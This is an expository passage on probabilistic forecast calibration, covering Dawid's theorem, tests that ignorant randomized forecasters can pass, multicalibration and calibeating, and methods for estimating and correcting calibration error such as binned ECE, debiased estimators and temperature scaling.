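Dawid's forecaster is a coherent Bayesian. Coherent means that the forecaster's probabilities obey the laws of probability, so no set of bets at those odds guarantees the forecaster a loss. Each day the forecaster uses everything learned so far to give a chance of rain for tomorrow.

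A critic picks test days by any rule that uses only information available at the time of the forecast. Let $y_i$ be the outcome on day $i$ and $p_i$ the forecast, and let $s_i$ be 1 if the critic includes the day and 0 if not. Dawid proved that the forecaster must give probability 1 to the following: if the critic picks infinitely many days, then

$$\frac{\sum_{i \le k} s_i\,(y_i - p_i)}{\sum_{i \le k} s_i} \to 0 \quad \text{as } k \to \infty.$$

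If the critic picks the days with forecasts close to 30%, the test checks ordinary calibration. The critic could also pick Tuesdays, or days that follow a wet day.

The proof treats the errors as winnings in a fair game. By the forecaster's own beliefs, $y_i - p_i$ has an expected value of zero every day, whatever has happened before. A running total with this property is a martingale. Now divide the error on the $n$th test day by $n$ before adding it. The variance of one outcome is at most 1/4, so the variance of the total is never more than

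$$\tfrac14\left(1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \dots\right) = \frac{\pi^2}{24} \approx 0.41.$$

A martingale with bounded variance converges with probability 1. By Kronecker's lemma, the plain average of the errors then goes to zero.

The proof doesn't use any facts about real weather. In a comment published with the paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane pointed out that someone who is sure of rain on every odd day and of dry weather on every even day is also coherent, so the theorem applies to them too.

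### Why Dawid found this destructive

Suppose that each day the forecaster states a median for the next day's maximum temperature in Denver, so that higher and lower temperatures are equally likely. By the forecaster's own beliefs, the results are like independent tosses of a fair coin, so the chance that the temperature exceeds the median on 80 or more of 100 days is about one in 1.8 billion. If that happens, the forecaster must still give the next median a 50% chance of being too low, having already taken the bad record into account when choosing it.

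Recalibration, the obvious remedy, would make the forecaster incoherent. If it has rained on only 20% of the days with a 30% forecast, the forecaster could say 20% whenever 30% comes to mind. But the forecaster already knew about those days when arriving at 30%, so changing the number would mean holding two different probabilities for one event on the same information.

Coherence forces forecasters to give probability zero to their own long-run miscalibration, even though miscalibration is common. Dawid thought that nobody should give probability zero to something that could really happen, unless it is as negligible as a dart landing on one exact point, and he wrote that this conflict had shaken his confidence in coherence as a universal standard. He suggested that people treat their own beliefs like a computer program for medical diagnosis, which doctors use while it works and change when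 its record becomes poor. He admitted that doing this is incoherent and might not produce better forecasts.

Kadane was less troubled, because a forecaster with the beliefs that the theorem assumes would need a perfect memory, and would have to foresee every possible observation and new theory and decide in advance how to react to each. Such a forecaster would already have decided how to respond to a bad run, and no finite run can contradict a claim about an infinite one. Real forecasters have not worked out their beliefs in this detail, so it is less clear that they are wrong to recalibrate.

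Seidenfeld (1985) concluded in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* that long-run calibration gives no reason to prefer one coherent opinion to another, because every coherent forecaster is almost sure of being calibrated in the long run.

### How rare is failure?

For any forecaster who doesn't randomize, some sequences of weather will make the forecasts miscalibrated. An adversary can produce one by making it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%. The statistician Mark Schervish showed in 1985 that there are uncountably many such sequences. Dawid replied that they must still be sparse in some sense, because every Bayesian whose forecasts are computable assigns them a total probability of zero.

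Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, shows that the sequences on which a forecaster fails are not sparse in the topological sense. He considers a very weak test, which measures only the average error on days with forecasts below 50% and the average error on days with forecasts of 50% or more. Two players take turns extending a sequence of weather, each adding as many days as they like. Player 1 wins if the forecaster passes the test on the resulting infinite sequence, and Player 2 wins otherwise.

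Player 2 can always win by copying Dawid's adversary for long enough on each turn. Suppose the forecaster has been perfectly calibrated for 1,000 days, with every forecast below 50%. If the forecaster stays below 50%, Player 2 can make the next 1,000 days wet, which raises the average error to at least 25 percentage points. If the forecaster switches to higher forecasts, Player 2 makes those days dry and builds up an error among the higher forecasts. Player 1 can bring the error back down, but Player 2 can keep raising it again forever, so it never settles at zero. By a theorem about such games, the sequences on which the forecaster passes form a "meagre" set, which topologists regard as negligible.

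Belot therefore questions whether rationality can require people to be certain of success when success is rare among the possibilities. But a set that is rare in this sense, called meagre, can still have probability 1. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, then with probability 1 heads will make up half of the tosses in the long run. Yet the sequences with this property are meagre, because a player who wants to spoil the frequency can always add a long enough run of heads. So Belot's result gives no reason to expect a good forecaster to fail on real weather. It does show that a Bayesian's certainty comes from their starting beliefs, since success is rare by another reasonable way of measuring the possibilities.

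### When forecasters must agree

A stricter test supports a stronger conclusion. In *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability*, Dawid (1985) required forecasts to be calibrated on the test days picked by each computable rule, meaning each rule that a computer program could apply to the past weather and the forecasts. He showed that any two sequences of forecasts that meet this criterion must agree in the long run.

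If a program can also calculate both forecasters' numbers, one rule picks the days on which the first forecaster's number is at least five percentage points higher than the second's. If there were infinitely many such days, both average forecasts would have to match the same frequency of rain, but they can't because they differ by at least five points. So there can be only finitely many such days.

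Dawid proposed treating the agreed numbers as the correct, objective probabilities for that sequence of weather. These probabilities depend on the information the forecasters use, so people who know only the past rainfall may settle on different numbers from people who also have satellite pictures. There may also be no successful forecasters to agree with one another, since Belot showed that every computable method fails even his weak test on typical sequences (in the topological sense).

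### Passing without knowing anything

Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who randomizes can be calibrated against any sequence, so a critic needs harder tests to find out who knows something. The survey *Calibration: Respice, Adspice, Prospice* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) illustrates this with weather that repeats the pattern dry, dry, wet, wet. A forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated over all days, the odd days and the even days. But it always rains after two dry days, so a critic who checks only the days that follow two dry ones will find the 50% forecasts badly wrong.

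The critic could therefore use many rules for picking test days. Ehud Lehrer showed in 2001 that a forecaster can also pass these tests when the rules depend on past outcomes. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra extended this in *Calibration with Many Checking Rules* (2003) to rules that also depend on the forecast. For any countable list of rules, they construct a forecasting method that is calibrated on the days each rule picks, whatever the weather does. The list can include every rule a computer could carry out.

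A forecaster has to learn some patterns to pass such a test. If one rule selects the days after two dry ones, the forecaster in the example must eventually give rain a probability close to 100% on those days. But the guarantee is only that the past record will eventually look right, with no limit on how long that takes.

In *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, Vovk and Shafer (2005) replace the critic with a sceptic who bets against the forecasts. The sceptic starts with one unit of money and may never go into debt. If the forecast is $p$ and the sceptic stakes $M$, the sceptic gains $M(1-p)$ if it rains and loses $Mp$ if it stays dry. A negative stake is a bet on dry weather. The forecaster fails if the sceptic becomes infinitely rich.

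A sceptic who cooperates with Dawid's adversary can double their money every day against a forecaster who doesn't randomize. For example, after a forecast of 40%, a stake of $1/0.6$ wins one unit when the adversary makes it rain. A sceptic who starts with one unit has more than a million after 20 days.

Betting makes it easy to combine tests. The sceptic can give half of the starting money to one betting strategy, a quarter to another, and so on. If the money in any of these strategies grows to infinity, the sceptic becomes infinitely rich. Vovk and Shafer proved that a forecaster can prevent this with probability 1 if two conditions hold. The sceptic must announce the day's bet for each possible forecast before the forecaster moves, and the adversary must choose the weather without seeing the forecaster's random draw.

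Their result also covers tests beyond calibration, such as the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far the running total of a random sequence strays from its expected value. A sequence can have the right frequency on every test set and still break this law. But combining many tests makes each one slower, because a strategy that starts with a thousandth of a unit of money must multiply it a thousandfold to reach one unit.

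### Any practical test

Alvaro Sandroni proved a related result in 2003 for tests that give a verdict after a fixed number of days. Suppose such a test has a probability of at least, say, 95% of passing anyone who states the true chances. Then there is a randomized forecasting method that requires no knowledge of the weather and passes with at least the same probability, whatever the sequence of weather. Vovk and Shafer show that, apart from technical details, this result follows from their own more general theorem, and Foster and Vohra explain it in their survey.

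The simplest case is a test that lasts one day. The test may fail someone who forecasts a 1% chance of rain if it then rains. But it can't fail someone who forecasts 50%, whether or not it rains, because the true chance might be 50%, and the test would then fail an honest expert half of the time. So anyone can pass by forecasting 50%.

This won't work over 100 days, because a good test can fail someone who says 50% every day and sees 80 wet days. Sandroni's proof therefore uses a minimax argument, as Hart's did. Suppose the adversary chooses at random among several theories of the weather and reveals the odds. Together, the theories and their odds form a single theory that gives a chance of rain for each day. The forecaster can state those chances and pass, since the test has to pass anyone who states the true chances. By the minimax theorem, some random mixture of forecasts must then pass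 even if the adversary doesn't reveal the odds.

Keeping the test secret doesn't help if the forecaster knows which good tests are possible, because a random choice among good tests is also a good test. Proper scoring rules don't solve the problem either. A Brier score of 0.25 is the best anyone can expect if the weather is a series of fair coin tosses, but it is poor if wet and dry days alternate. To set a passing score, the examiner would already need to know how predictable the weather is.

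### Ways around the impossibility

Sandroni's theorem depends on several assumptions, and each reply drops at least one of them. Some drop the time limit. Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg designed a test of the whole forecasting method, including what it would have forecast after weather that never happened. A forecaster who randomizes could still pass their original version. They then assumed the continuum hypothesis, an axiom about the sizes of infinite sets, and found a test that no ignorant forecaster can pass. Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni replaced that assumption with the less controversial axiom of choice.

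One test fails an ignorant forecaster after finitely many days, although an expert has to wait forever to pass. The number of days depends on the forecaster and can be enormous. If the examiner may use only the forecasts actually issued, ignorant forecasters can pass every test that an expert would reliably pass.

Comparing forecasters is more practical. In the town described earlier, one calibrated forecaster always says 30%, and another, the expert, says 60% on cloudy mornings. Suppose half the mornings are cloudy and the expert correctly says 0% on the clear ones. Feinberg and Colin Stewart's cross-calibration test checks each forecaster separately on the days when the others gave a particular forecast. It rains on 60% of the days when the expert says 60%, so the forecaster who always says 30% fails the test.

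Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein use a test that resembles a likelihood ratio, which compares the probabilities that the forecasters gave to the weather that occurred. Over 20 typical days in this town, ten of them cloudy, the expert's forecasts give the observed weather a probability about 240 times as high as the constant forecasts do. Their test can therefore produce a result in a fixed time.

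These comparisons work only if one forecaster, the expert, knows the true chances and the others don't know the expert's method in advance. Someone who knew the method could treat the expert's forecasts and the rule for comparing them as a known test, and learn to pass it. Olszewski and Sandroni proved that if nobody knows the true chances, all the forecasters can independently pass a comparative test with false forecasts.

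Another approach limits how much computation the forecaster can do. Lance Fortnow and Vohra treat the weather as a string of ones and zeros that encodes a large number, followed by its factors. Their test fails anyone who doesn't give high probability to the correct factors when they appear. The tester can check the factors quickly by multiplying them, but an ignorant forecaster would have to find them. The test therefore works if large numbers can't be factored efficiently. It shows that passing a test can take much more computation than running it, but only on a problem chosen to be hard. Passing an ordinary calibration test takes far less computation, since Foster's hedging method requires only a small table.

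Finally, an examiner can restrict which theories are allowed. Suppose everyone knows that the chance of rain is either 20% every day or 80% every day, and the test requires forecasters to choose one at the start. After 100 days the wrong choice will be obvious, so an ignorant forecaster has only an even chance of passing. Sandroni's argument fails here because a random choice between the two theories is not itself an allowed theory. If it were, the forecaster could start at 50% and move towards whichever number the weather supported.

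Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues proposed a more natural restriction, allowing only theories that forecasters can learn from data and under which new evidence eventually makes little difference to predictions about the distant future. In their test, the forecaster names a date by which they will have learned enough to predict long-run frequencies precisely. Only an informed forecaster can do this. The examiner has to know beforehand that the true theory is in the allowed class, because an expert whose theory lies outside it would also fail.

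### Multicalibration

Multicalibration aims to make forecasts more useful rather than to identify experts. It requires calibration within each of many overlapping groups, which stops errors in different groups from cancelling out, as they did for winter and summer rain. Suppose a model gives each of 400 patients a 20% risk of a disease, and 80 of them develop it. The model is perfectly calibrated overall, but 60 of the 200 smokers become ill and only 20 of the 200 non-smokers do. Its estimates are therefore ten percentage points too low for smokers and ten points too high for non-smokers.

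A developer can correct one group at a time. In the table, the developer first corrects the estimates by smoking status, then by age.

| Patients (100 in each row) | Ill | First estimate | After correcting for smoking | After correcting for age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers, 60 or over | 40 | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Smokers, under 60 | 20 | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Non-smokers, 60 or over | 20 | 20% | 10% | 20% |
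| Non-smokers, under 60 | 0 | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Brier score | | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

After the first correction, the model is calibrated for smokers and for non-smokers. But 40% of the older patients given a 30% estimate become ill, so the developer has to correct those estimates too.

When groups overlap, correcting one can upset another, but the process eventually ends because every correction improves the Brier score. If the developer shifts the estimates for a share $w$ of the patients by $\delta$ to match the observed frequency, the score falls by exactly $w\delta^2$. In the example, each round of corrections changes every estimate by 0.1, so the score falls by 0.01. If the developer corrects only gaps of at least five percentage points that affect at least 1% of patients, each correction lowers the score by at least 0.000025. The score starts at 0.16 and can't fall below zero, so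 there can be at most 6,400 corrections.

The guarantee covers only the listed groups. Suppose the four rows instead had 10, 30, 30 and 10 ill patients. An estimate of 20% would be right for smokers, non-smokers, older patients and younger patients, but wrong by ten points in every row.

When forecasts are made one at a time, a group works like a rule for picking test days, so the results on many rules apply here too. A forecaster who starts with no knowledge can achieve multicalibration for a fixed list of groups by randomizing. Multicalibration therefore doesn't prove expertise, but it does protect people in the listed groups from errors that would cancel out in the overall record.

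### Calibeating

A forecaster who uses a hedging method to become calibrated may discard knowledge of the weather. Foster and Hart's method, calibeating, keeps a rival forecaster's grouping of days and corrects only the probability given to each group. Each time the rival gives a forecast, the calibeater looks up the earlier days on which the rival gave the same forecast and announces how often it rained on them.

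In one example, wet and dry days alternate. A rival forecaster gives a 75% chance of rain before every wet day and 25% before every dry day, which separates the two perfectly but is poorly calibrated. The calibeater bases its forecast on earlier days when the rival gave the same number. The first time the rival uses each number, there are no such days, so the calibeater says 50%.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
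|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | wet | dry | wet | dry | wet | dry |
| Rival | 75% | 25% | 75% | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| Calibeater | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The rival's refinement score is 0, so its Brier score of 0.0625 is entirely calibration error. The calibeater has a squared error of 0.25 on each of the first two days and none after that. Its Brier score equals the rival's after eight days and is 0.005 after 100.

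The method works for any weather and any rival, even if an adversary controls both. To see why, take the days on which the rival gave one particular forecast. Let $y_i$ be the outcome on the $i$th of them, and let $\mu_i$ be the average of the first $i$ outcomes. Foster and Hart's proof rests on an identity for the variance, which amounts to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - \mu_n)^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{i-1}{i}\,(y_i - \mu_{i-1})^2.$$

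The left side is the contribution of these days to the rival's refinement score, before dividing by the total number of days. The calibeater's squared errors are $(y_i - \mu_{i-1})^2$, so the right side omits only a fraction $1/i$ of the $i$-th error. No squared error is more than 1, so the calibeater's extra loss is at most $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n$, which is at most $\ln n + 1$. Over 1,000 days this is less than 8, or 0.008 per day.

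If the rival uses $N$ different forecasts over $t$ days, the calibeater's Brier score exceeds the rival's refinement score by at most

$$\frac{N}{t}\left(\ln\frac{t}{N} + 1\right).$$

The calibeater is guaranteed to beat the rival once this is smaller than the rival's calibration score. If the rival uses two forecast values and has a calibration score of 0.01, that takes a little over 1,500 days. If the rival never repeats a forecast, the calibeater has no past outcomes to average.

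The calibeater can also beat several rivals at once by forecasting the average outcome on past days when the rivals gave the same combination of forecasts as today. This takes longer, because two rivals who each use 11 probabilities can produce 121 combinations.

A calibeater may be miscalibrated, in which case someone else can calibeat it. Foster and Hart therefore consider a forecaster that calibeats its own forecasts. It would need a forecast equal to the past frequency of rain on days with that same forecast. Such a forecast may not exist, but choosing at random between nearby forecasts solves the problem on average. This gives another proof that calibration is possible. A forecaster that applies the same idea to combinations of a rival's forecasts and its own can both be calibrated and calibeat the rival.

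### Other scoring rules

Foster and Hart define calibeating using the Brier score, but people with different stakes may care about other scores. In 2026 Foster and Hart proved that if a forecaster's ordinary calibration score shrinks to zero, so does the calibration score under every other bounded proper scoring rule. The theorem doesn't cover the logarithmic score, which is unbounded.

Calibeating doesn't carry over in the same way. In the counterexample, it rains on five of ten days, and a rival and a newcomer are both perfectly calibrated. The spherical score, another bounded proper rule, has a penalty of $1 - r/\sqrt{p^2 + (1-p)^2}$, where $p$ is the forecast and $r$ is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The last column counts the mistakes of someone who guesses the more likely weather each day and always makes the same guess when the forecast is 50%.

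| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score | Spherical score | Wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival | 20% on five days (one wet), 80% on five days (four wet) | 0.16 | 0.1754 | 2 |
| Newcomer | 0% on two dry days, 50% on six days (three wet), 100% on two wet days | 0.15 | 0.1757 | 3 |

The newcomer calibeats the rival by the Brier score but loses narrowly by the spherical score. Someone who only needs to guess the weather does better with the rival. A person who would lose heavily by being caught in the rain might prefer the newcomer, because they could safely leave the umbrella at home on two days.

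The running-average method does better than this example suggests, since it calibeats the rival under every proper scoring rule whose penalties change gradually with the forecast. But it can still fail people who act on a sharp threshold. Suppose dry and wet days alternate, starting with a dry one, and the rival gives the same forecast every day. The calibeater's forecast is then the frequency of rain so far, which is 50% before each dry day and lower before each wet one, as in the earlier example of alternating days. Someone who expects rain whenever the forecast is at least 50% is wrong every day, but would be wrong only half the time with a constant forecast of 50%.

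A forecaster calibeats a rival under every bounded proper scoring rule if they are calibrated on each combination of the rival's forecast and their own. The newcomer in the table fails this condition because it never rained when the rival said 20% and the newcomer said 50%. Foster and Hart's randomized method meets this stronger condition up to a small error, which shrinks with a finer grid of probabilities and a longer time. The condition is a form of multicalibration in which the rival's forecasts define the groups.

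## Estimating calibration from limited data

Calibration concerns long-run frequencies, but a real forecaster has only a limited number of forecasts with known outcomes. The usual estimate of calibration error, the binned ECE, can be badly wrong when that number is small.

### The binned estimate

The ECE is the average gap between forecast and frequency across the bins, weighted by the number of forecasts in each. Here is an invented record of 200 forecasts in five bins:

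| Bin | Forecasts | Average forecast | Events | Frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 60 | 8% | 9 | 15% | 0.07 |
| 20–40% | 40 | 30% | 14 | 35% | 0.05 |
| 40–60% | 20 | 50% | 9 | 45% | 0.05 |
| 60–80% | 30 | 71% | 18 | 60% | 0.11 |
| 80–100% | 50 | 94% | 43 | 86% | 0.08 |

Multiplying each gap by its number of forecasts, adding up and dividing by 200 gives

$$\frac{4.2 + 2.0 + 1.0 + 3.3 + 4.0}{200} = 0.0725.$$

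The forecaster looks overconfident by about seven percentage points, but some of this may be luck.

### Noise inflates the estimate

Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes 200 forecasts, spread evenly over ten bins. Each bin has 20 forecasts. In the bin around 45%, the observed frequency has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.45 \times 0.55/20} = 0.111$. A normally distributed quantity is on average $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ standard deviations from its mean, so the expected gap in this bin is about 0.089. In the bin around 5% it is about 0.039. Averaging over all ten bins gives

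$$0.80 \times \frac{1}{10}\sum_p \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{20}} \approx 0.80 \times 0.089 \approx 0.07.$$

The true ECE is zero, but the estimate averages 0.07 because ECE uses absolute differences, so a bin with too many events does not offset a bin with too few. For $N$ forecasts spread evenly over $K$ bins, chance alone produces an estimated ECE of about $0.31\sqrt{K/N}$. With ten bins, reducing this to 0.01 takes about 10,000 forecasts.

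Perfectly calibrated forecasts with the same averages and bin sizes as the invented record would have an average ECE of about 0.045, so the forecaster's 0.0725 is much weaker evidence of miscalibration than it seems.

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a million sets of 200 forecasts. They copied the spread of confidence from a real image classifier but made the forecasts perfectly calibrated. The binned ECE still indicated large errors. They also found that this upward bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models, so it shrinks the apparent difference between well and poorly calibrated ones.

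### Wide bins hide errors

Binning can also make the estimate too low. Suppose a forecaster says 62% on 50 days, of which 40 are wet, and 78% on another 50 days, of which 30 are wet. The first forecast is 18 points too low and the second is 18 points too high. But a bin from 60% to 80% contains all 100 days, with an average forecast of 70% and 70 wet days, so its gap is zero.

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that, apart from sampling noise, binning can only lower the measured error. For any choice of bins, they could construct a case where the binned error is zero but the true error is at least 0.49. They also measured the root-mean-square calibration error of a real image classifier on 25,000 images. The measured error was about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as large.

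More bins therefore reduce the hidden error but increase the noise. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) calls these two problems binning bias and statistical bias. If the observed frequency changes smoothly with the forecast, the hidden error is at most of order $1/K$ and the noise of order $\sqrt{K/N}$. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, show that the best balance is then on the order of $N^{1/3}$ bins. That suggests roughly 10 bins for 1,000 forecasts and 100 for a million. Foster's method for calibrated forecasting needs a grid of about $T^{1/3}$ probabilities for the same reason.

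### How the bins can change a ranking

Bins can have equal widths or equal numbers of forecasts. Suppose two models each say 65% on 100 questions and 95% on another 100.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Events at 65% | 75 | 61 |
| Events at 95% | 85 | 91 |
| ECE, two equal-width bins | 0 | 0.04 |
| ECE, two equal-count bins | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| ECE, five equal-width bins | 0.10 | 0.04 |

With two equal-width bins, all the forecasts fall in the bin from 50% to 100%, where A's errors cancel, so A looks perfectly calibrated and B looks worse. Using equal-count bins or five equal-width bins separates the two forecasts and reverses the order.

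Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-count bins give less biased estimates than equal-width bins. The choice matters because developers use ECE to decide how to correct a model. For ten image classifiers, Roelofs and colleagues used different estimates of calibration error to choose among three correction methods. They picked the best method for only three classifiers when they used the standard ECE with 15 equal-width bins, and for seven when they used an estimate they had designed.

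### Why no estimator is always reliable

No estimator can fix these problems without assumptions. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, state this precisely for squared calibration error, which is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the true frequency at that probability. Take any estimator and any number of forecasts, and suppose that the forecaster can use every probability in a small range around $c$. Then there is some situation in which the average estimate is wrong by at least

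$$\frac{c(1-c)}{2}.$$

For $c = 50\%$ this is 0.125, which is the squared error of a forecaster who is always wrong by 35 percentage points.

To see why, imagine two towns where every forecast is very close to 50%, with so many decimal places that no number repeats. In one town, the chance of rain each day equals the forecast, so the squared calibration error is zero. In the other, each number has a fixed outcome, so that it would always rain after a forecast of 50.0317%, for example, and never after 50.0318%. The two kinds of number are finely mixed, and about half of the days are wet. Every forecast in this town is about 50 percentage points from the true frequency for that number, so the squared error is about 0.25.

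Someone who sees each number only once can't tell the two towns apart, so any estimator must give the same answer on average in both. The true values are 0 and 0.25, so the best compromise is 0.125, which is off by 0.125 in each town. A longer record doesn't help, because the numbers still don't repeat.

Calibration is hard to estimate when each forecast value has only a few outcomes. Methods for handling this usually assume that events with similar forecasts happen at similar frequencies. A forecaster can also avoid the problem by using only a few values, such as multiples of 10%, so that each has many outcomes.

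### Better estimates

**Debiased estimates** subtract the part of the gap that noise would be expected to produce. In a bin of $n_b$ forecasts with average $\bar p_b$ and observed frequency $\bar y_b$, chance adds the variance of that frequency to the expected squared gap. Kumar and colleagues study a correction that meteorologists had already developed, which replaces each squared gap with

$$(\bar y_b - \bar p_b)^2 - \frac{\bar y_b(1-\bar y_b)}{n_b - 1}.$$

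If 16 of 20 events forecast at 70% happen, the squared gap is 0.01 and the correction is $0.8 \times 0.2/19 = 0.0084$, which leaves 0.0016. Some bins will have negative corrected values, which offset bins where chance made the gap too large. As a result, with 100 times as many bins, the corrected estimate needs only about ten times as many forecasts to reach the same relative accuracy, while the uncorrected estimate needs about 100 times as many. For absolute gaps, *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) describes a similar correction that calculates the average gap due to noise and subtracts it.

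These corrections assume that outcomes are independent and that errors don't cancel within bins, so they would still miss the errors of the forecaster who says 62% and 78%.

**Monotone estimates** assume that events never become less frequent as the stated probability rises. Roelofs and colleagues' estimate increases the number of equal-count bins until the observed frequencies stop rising from each bin to the next. Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing step function closest to the outcomes. If three groups of equal size have frequencies of 40%, 60% and 50%, it merges the last two and gives both 55%. The assumption is reasonable for most trained models, but it would hide a fault in a model whose answers at 99% confidence were less reliable than those at 90%.

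**Kernel-smoothed estimates** replace bins with a weighted average that gives nearby forecasts more weight. This removes the jumps at bin edges, but the analyst must choose how quickly the weights fall with distance. A wide average hides errors just as a wide bin does. One version, smooth ECE, sets the width automatically. *$L_2$-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (Fujisawa and Futami, 2025) uses the smooth calibration error instead of binned ECE because binned ECE is numerically unstable.

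**Held-out estimates** look for errors in one part of the data and measure them in another. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, divide the forecasts into five parts. They train a model on four parts to predict whether each forecast in the fifth is too high or too low, and then bet accordingly. If the model judges a forecast $p$ too low, the bet wins $y - p$, and if it judges the forecast too high, the bet wins $p - y$. Suppose events forecast at 80% really happen 70% of the time. Betting that the forecast is too high wins 0.8 on 30% of occasions and loses 0.2 on the other 70%, for an average of

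$$0.3 \times 0.8 - 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.10,$$

which is exactly the calibration gap. A bet in the wrong direction loses 0.10 on average. The average winnings therefore can't exceed the true ECE in expectation, but they can fall well short of it if the model misses real errors. This guarantee needs no assumption about smoothness, only that the held-out forecasts are independent of the ones used for training.

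Berta and colleagues tested 17 estimators on 176 binary classifiers, generating new outcomes from known probabilities so they could calculate the true error. V-ECE and its variants overestimated the ECE in 13% to 34% of cases, while most estimators that fitted and measured errors on the same data did so in 69% to 98%. V-ECE's estimate was typically 84% of the true ECE but only 37% of the true squared error, because the squared error depends on the size of each gap as well as its direction. Ordinary ECE with 15 equal-count bins was about as accurate as V-ECE for absolute gaps, so a complicated method isn't always necessary with a thousand or more forecasts.

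**The ranking approach** uses pairs of neighbouring forecasts. Chatterjee and Barber sort the forecasts from lowest to highest, multiply each error by the next one, and average the products:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}(y_i - p_i)(y_{i+1} - p_{i+1}).$$

Suppose two events each have a forecast of 70% and a true chance of 60%. Each error is $+0.3$ with probability 0.6 and $-0.7$ with probability 0.4, so its average is $-0.1$. The errors are independent, so their product averages $(-0.1)^2 = 0.01$, the squared calibration gap. Squaring a single error would give 0.25 on average, of which 0.24 is noise.

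The method requires no choice of bins. On average, its estimate of the squared error is never too high and is too low by at most $(V+1)/N$, where $V$ is the total up-and-down movement of the gap across the range of forecasts. If the gap falls steadily from $+10$ to $-10$ points, $V$ is 0.2, and the shortfall with $N = 1{,}000$ forecasts is at most 0.0012. In the second town, $V$ is so large that this bound is useless. The estimate also varies by chance. For 1,000 perfectly calibrated forecasts spread evenly from 0% to 100%, its standard deviation is about 0.006, more than half of the squared error caused by a constant ten-point gap.

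All these methods assume that the recorded outcomes are correct. Suppose a model is right on 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, but a grader marks a tenth of the right answers as wrong. The measured frequency will be 81%, no matter how many answers the grader checks. Hanada and Futami show that taking a majority vote among several graders doesn't generally remove this kind of bias, and they correct for it by estimating each grader's error rates.

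### Confidence intervals and tests

A common way to get a confidence interval is to resample the forecasts many times with replacement and recalculate the ECE each time. This shows how much the estimate varies but doesn't remove its bias, so the interval can exclude zero even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) therefore starts from a debiased estimate of the squared error. The estimate's remaining bias shrinks as the bins get narrower, if the outcome frequencies change smoothly with the forecast. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) gives upper limits on the error, which are more useful for certifying that a model is well calibrated. These limits also depend on how irregular the frequencies can be.

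Testing whether a forecaster is perfectly calibrated is easier, because perfect calibration implies that each event's chance equals its forecast probability. The tester can simulate each outcome by tossing a coin weighted to that probability, calculate the ECE of the simulated outcomes, and repeat this thousands of times. For the invented record of 200 forecasts, roughly one simulation in twenty would give an ECE of 0.0725 or more, so the evidence of miscalibration is borderline.

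Such a test is a poor measure of the size of the error, because it will detect even a trivial gap given enough forecasts and miss a serious one given too few. *T-Cal* (2022) compared debiased estimates with test results for several image classifiers and found no clear relation between them.

The number of forecasts needed depends on the stated probability. The table covers events that all have the same forecast and happen five percentage points less often than stated. It uses the usual 5% risk of a false alarm.

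| Stated probability | True frequency | Forecasts for a 5-point gap to reach the edge of chance | Forecasts to detect it 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | about 385 | about 800 |
| 95% | 90% | about 75 | about 200 |

The middle column comes from setting $1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ equal to 0.05. With that many forecasts, a real five-point gap still goes undetected about half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the observed gap as to widen it. Detecting the gap takes fewer forecasts near 95% because outcomes there vary less. A five-point gap is also more serious there, since it doubles the number of failures.

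These figures apply to a single bin. Ten bins near the middle of the scale would need about 8,000 forecasts, and someone who tested each bin separately would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Tests for any pattern of miscalibration can need even more data. With evenly spread forecasts, a constant five-point gap would reach the cutoff of Chatterjee and Barber's test only after about 14,000 forecasts. The calculations also assume independent outcomes, but twenty forecasts about the same election may provide little more evidence than one.

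### Recalibration

Once there is enough data to measure miscalibration, a developer can use the same data to correct future forecasts. The three most common methods start with past forecasts and outcomes that the model didn't train on.

Platt scaling converts each forecast probability $p$ to log-odds, $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, replaces $z$ with $az + b$, and converts the result back to a probability. It uses the values of $a$ and $b$ that give the best logarithmic score on the past data. Changing $a$ makes all the forecasts more or less extreme, and changing $b$ raises or lowers them all.

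Temperature scaling adjusts only one number, the temperature $T$, and replaces $z$ with $z/T$. A temperature above 1 moves forecasts towards 50%, and one below 1 moves them towards 0% or 100%. With more than two possible answers, the method divides the model's raw score for each answer by $T$ before turning the scores into probabilities. The order of the answers stays the same, so the model's accuracy doesn't change.

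Suppose a model says 95% on 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 800 right. The log-odds of 95% are 2.94 and those of 80% are 1.39, so the best temperature is $2.94/1.39 \approx 2.12$. The same temperature then applies to every other forecast:

| Original forecast | Log-odds | Divided by 2.12 | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 1.39 | 80% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.16 | 90% |

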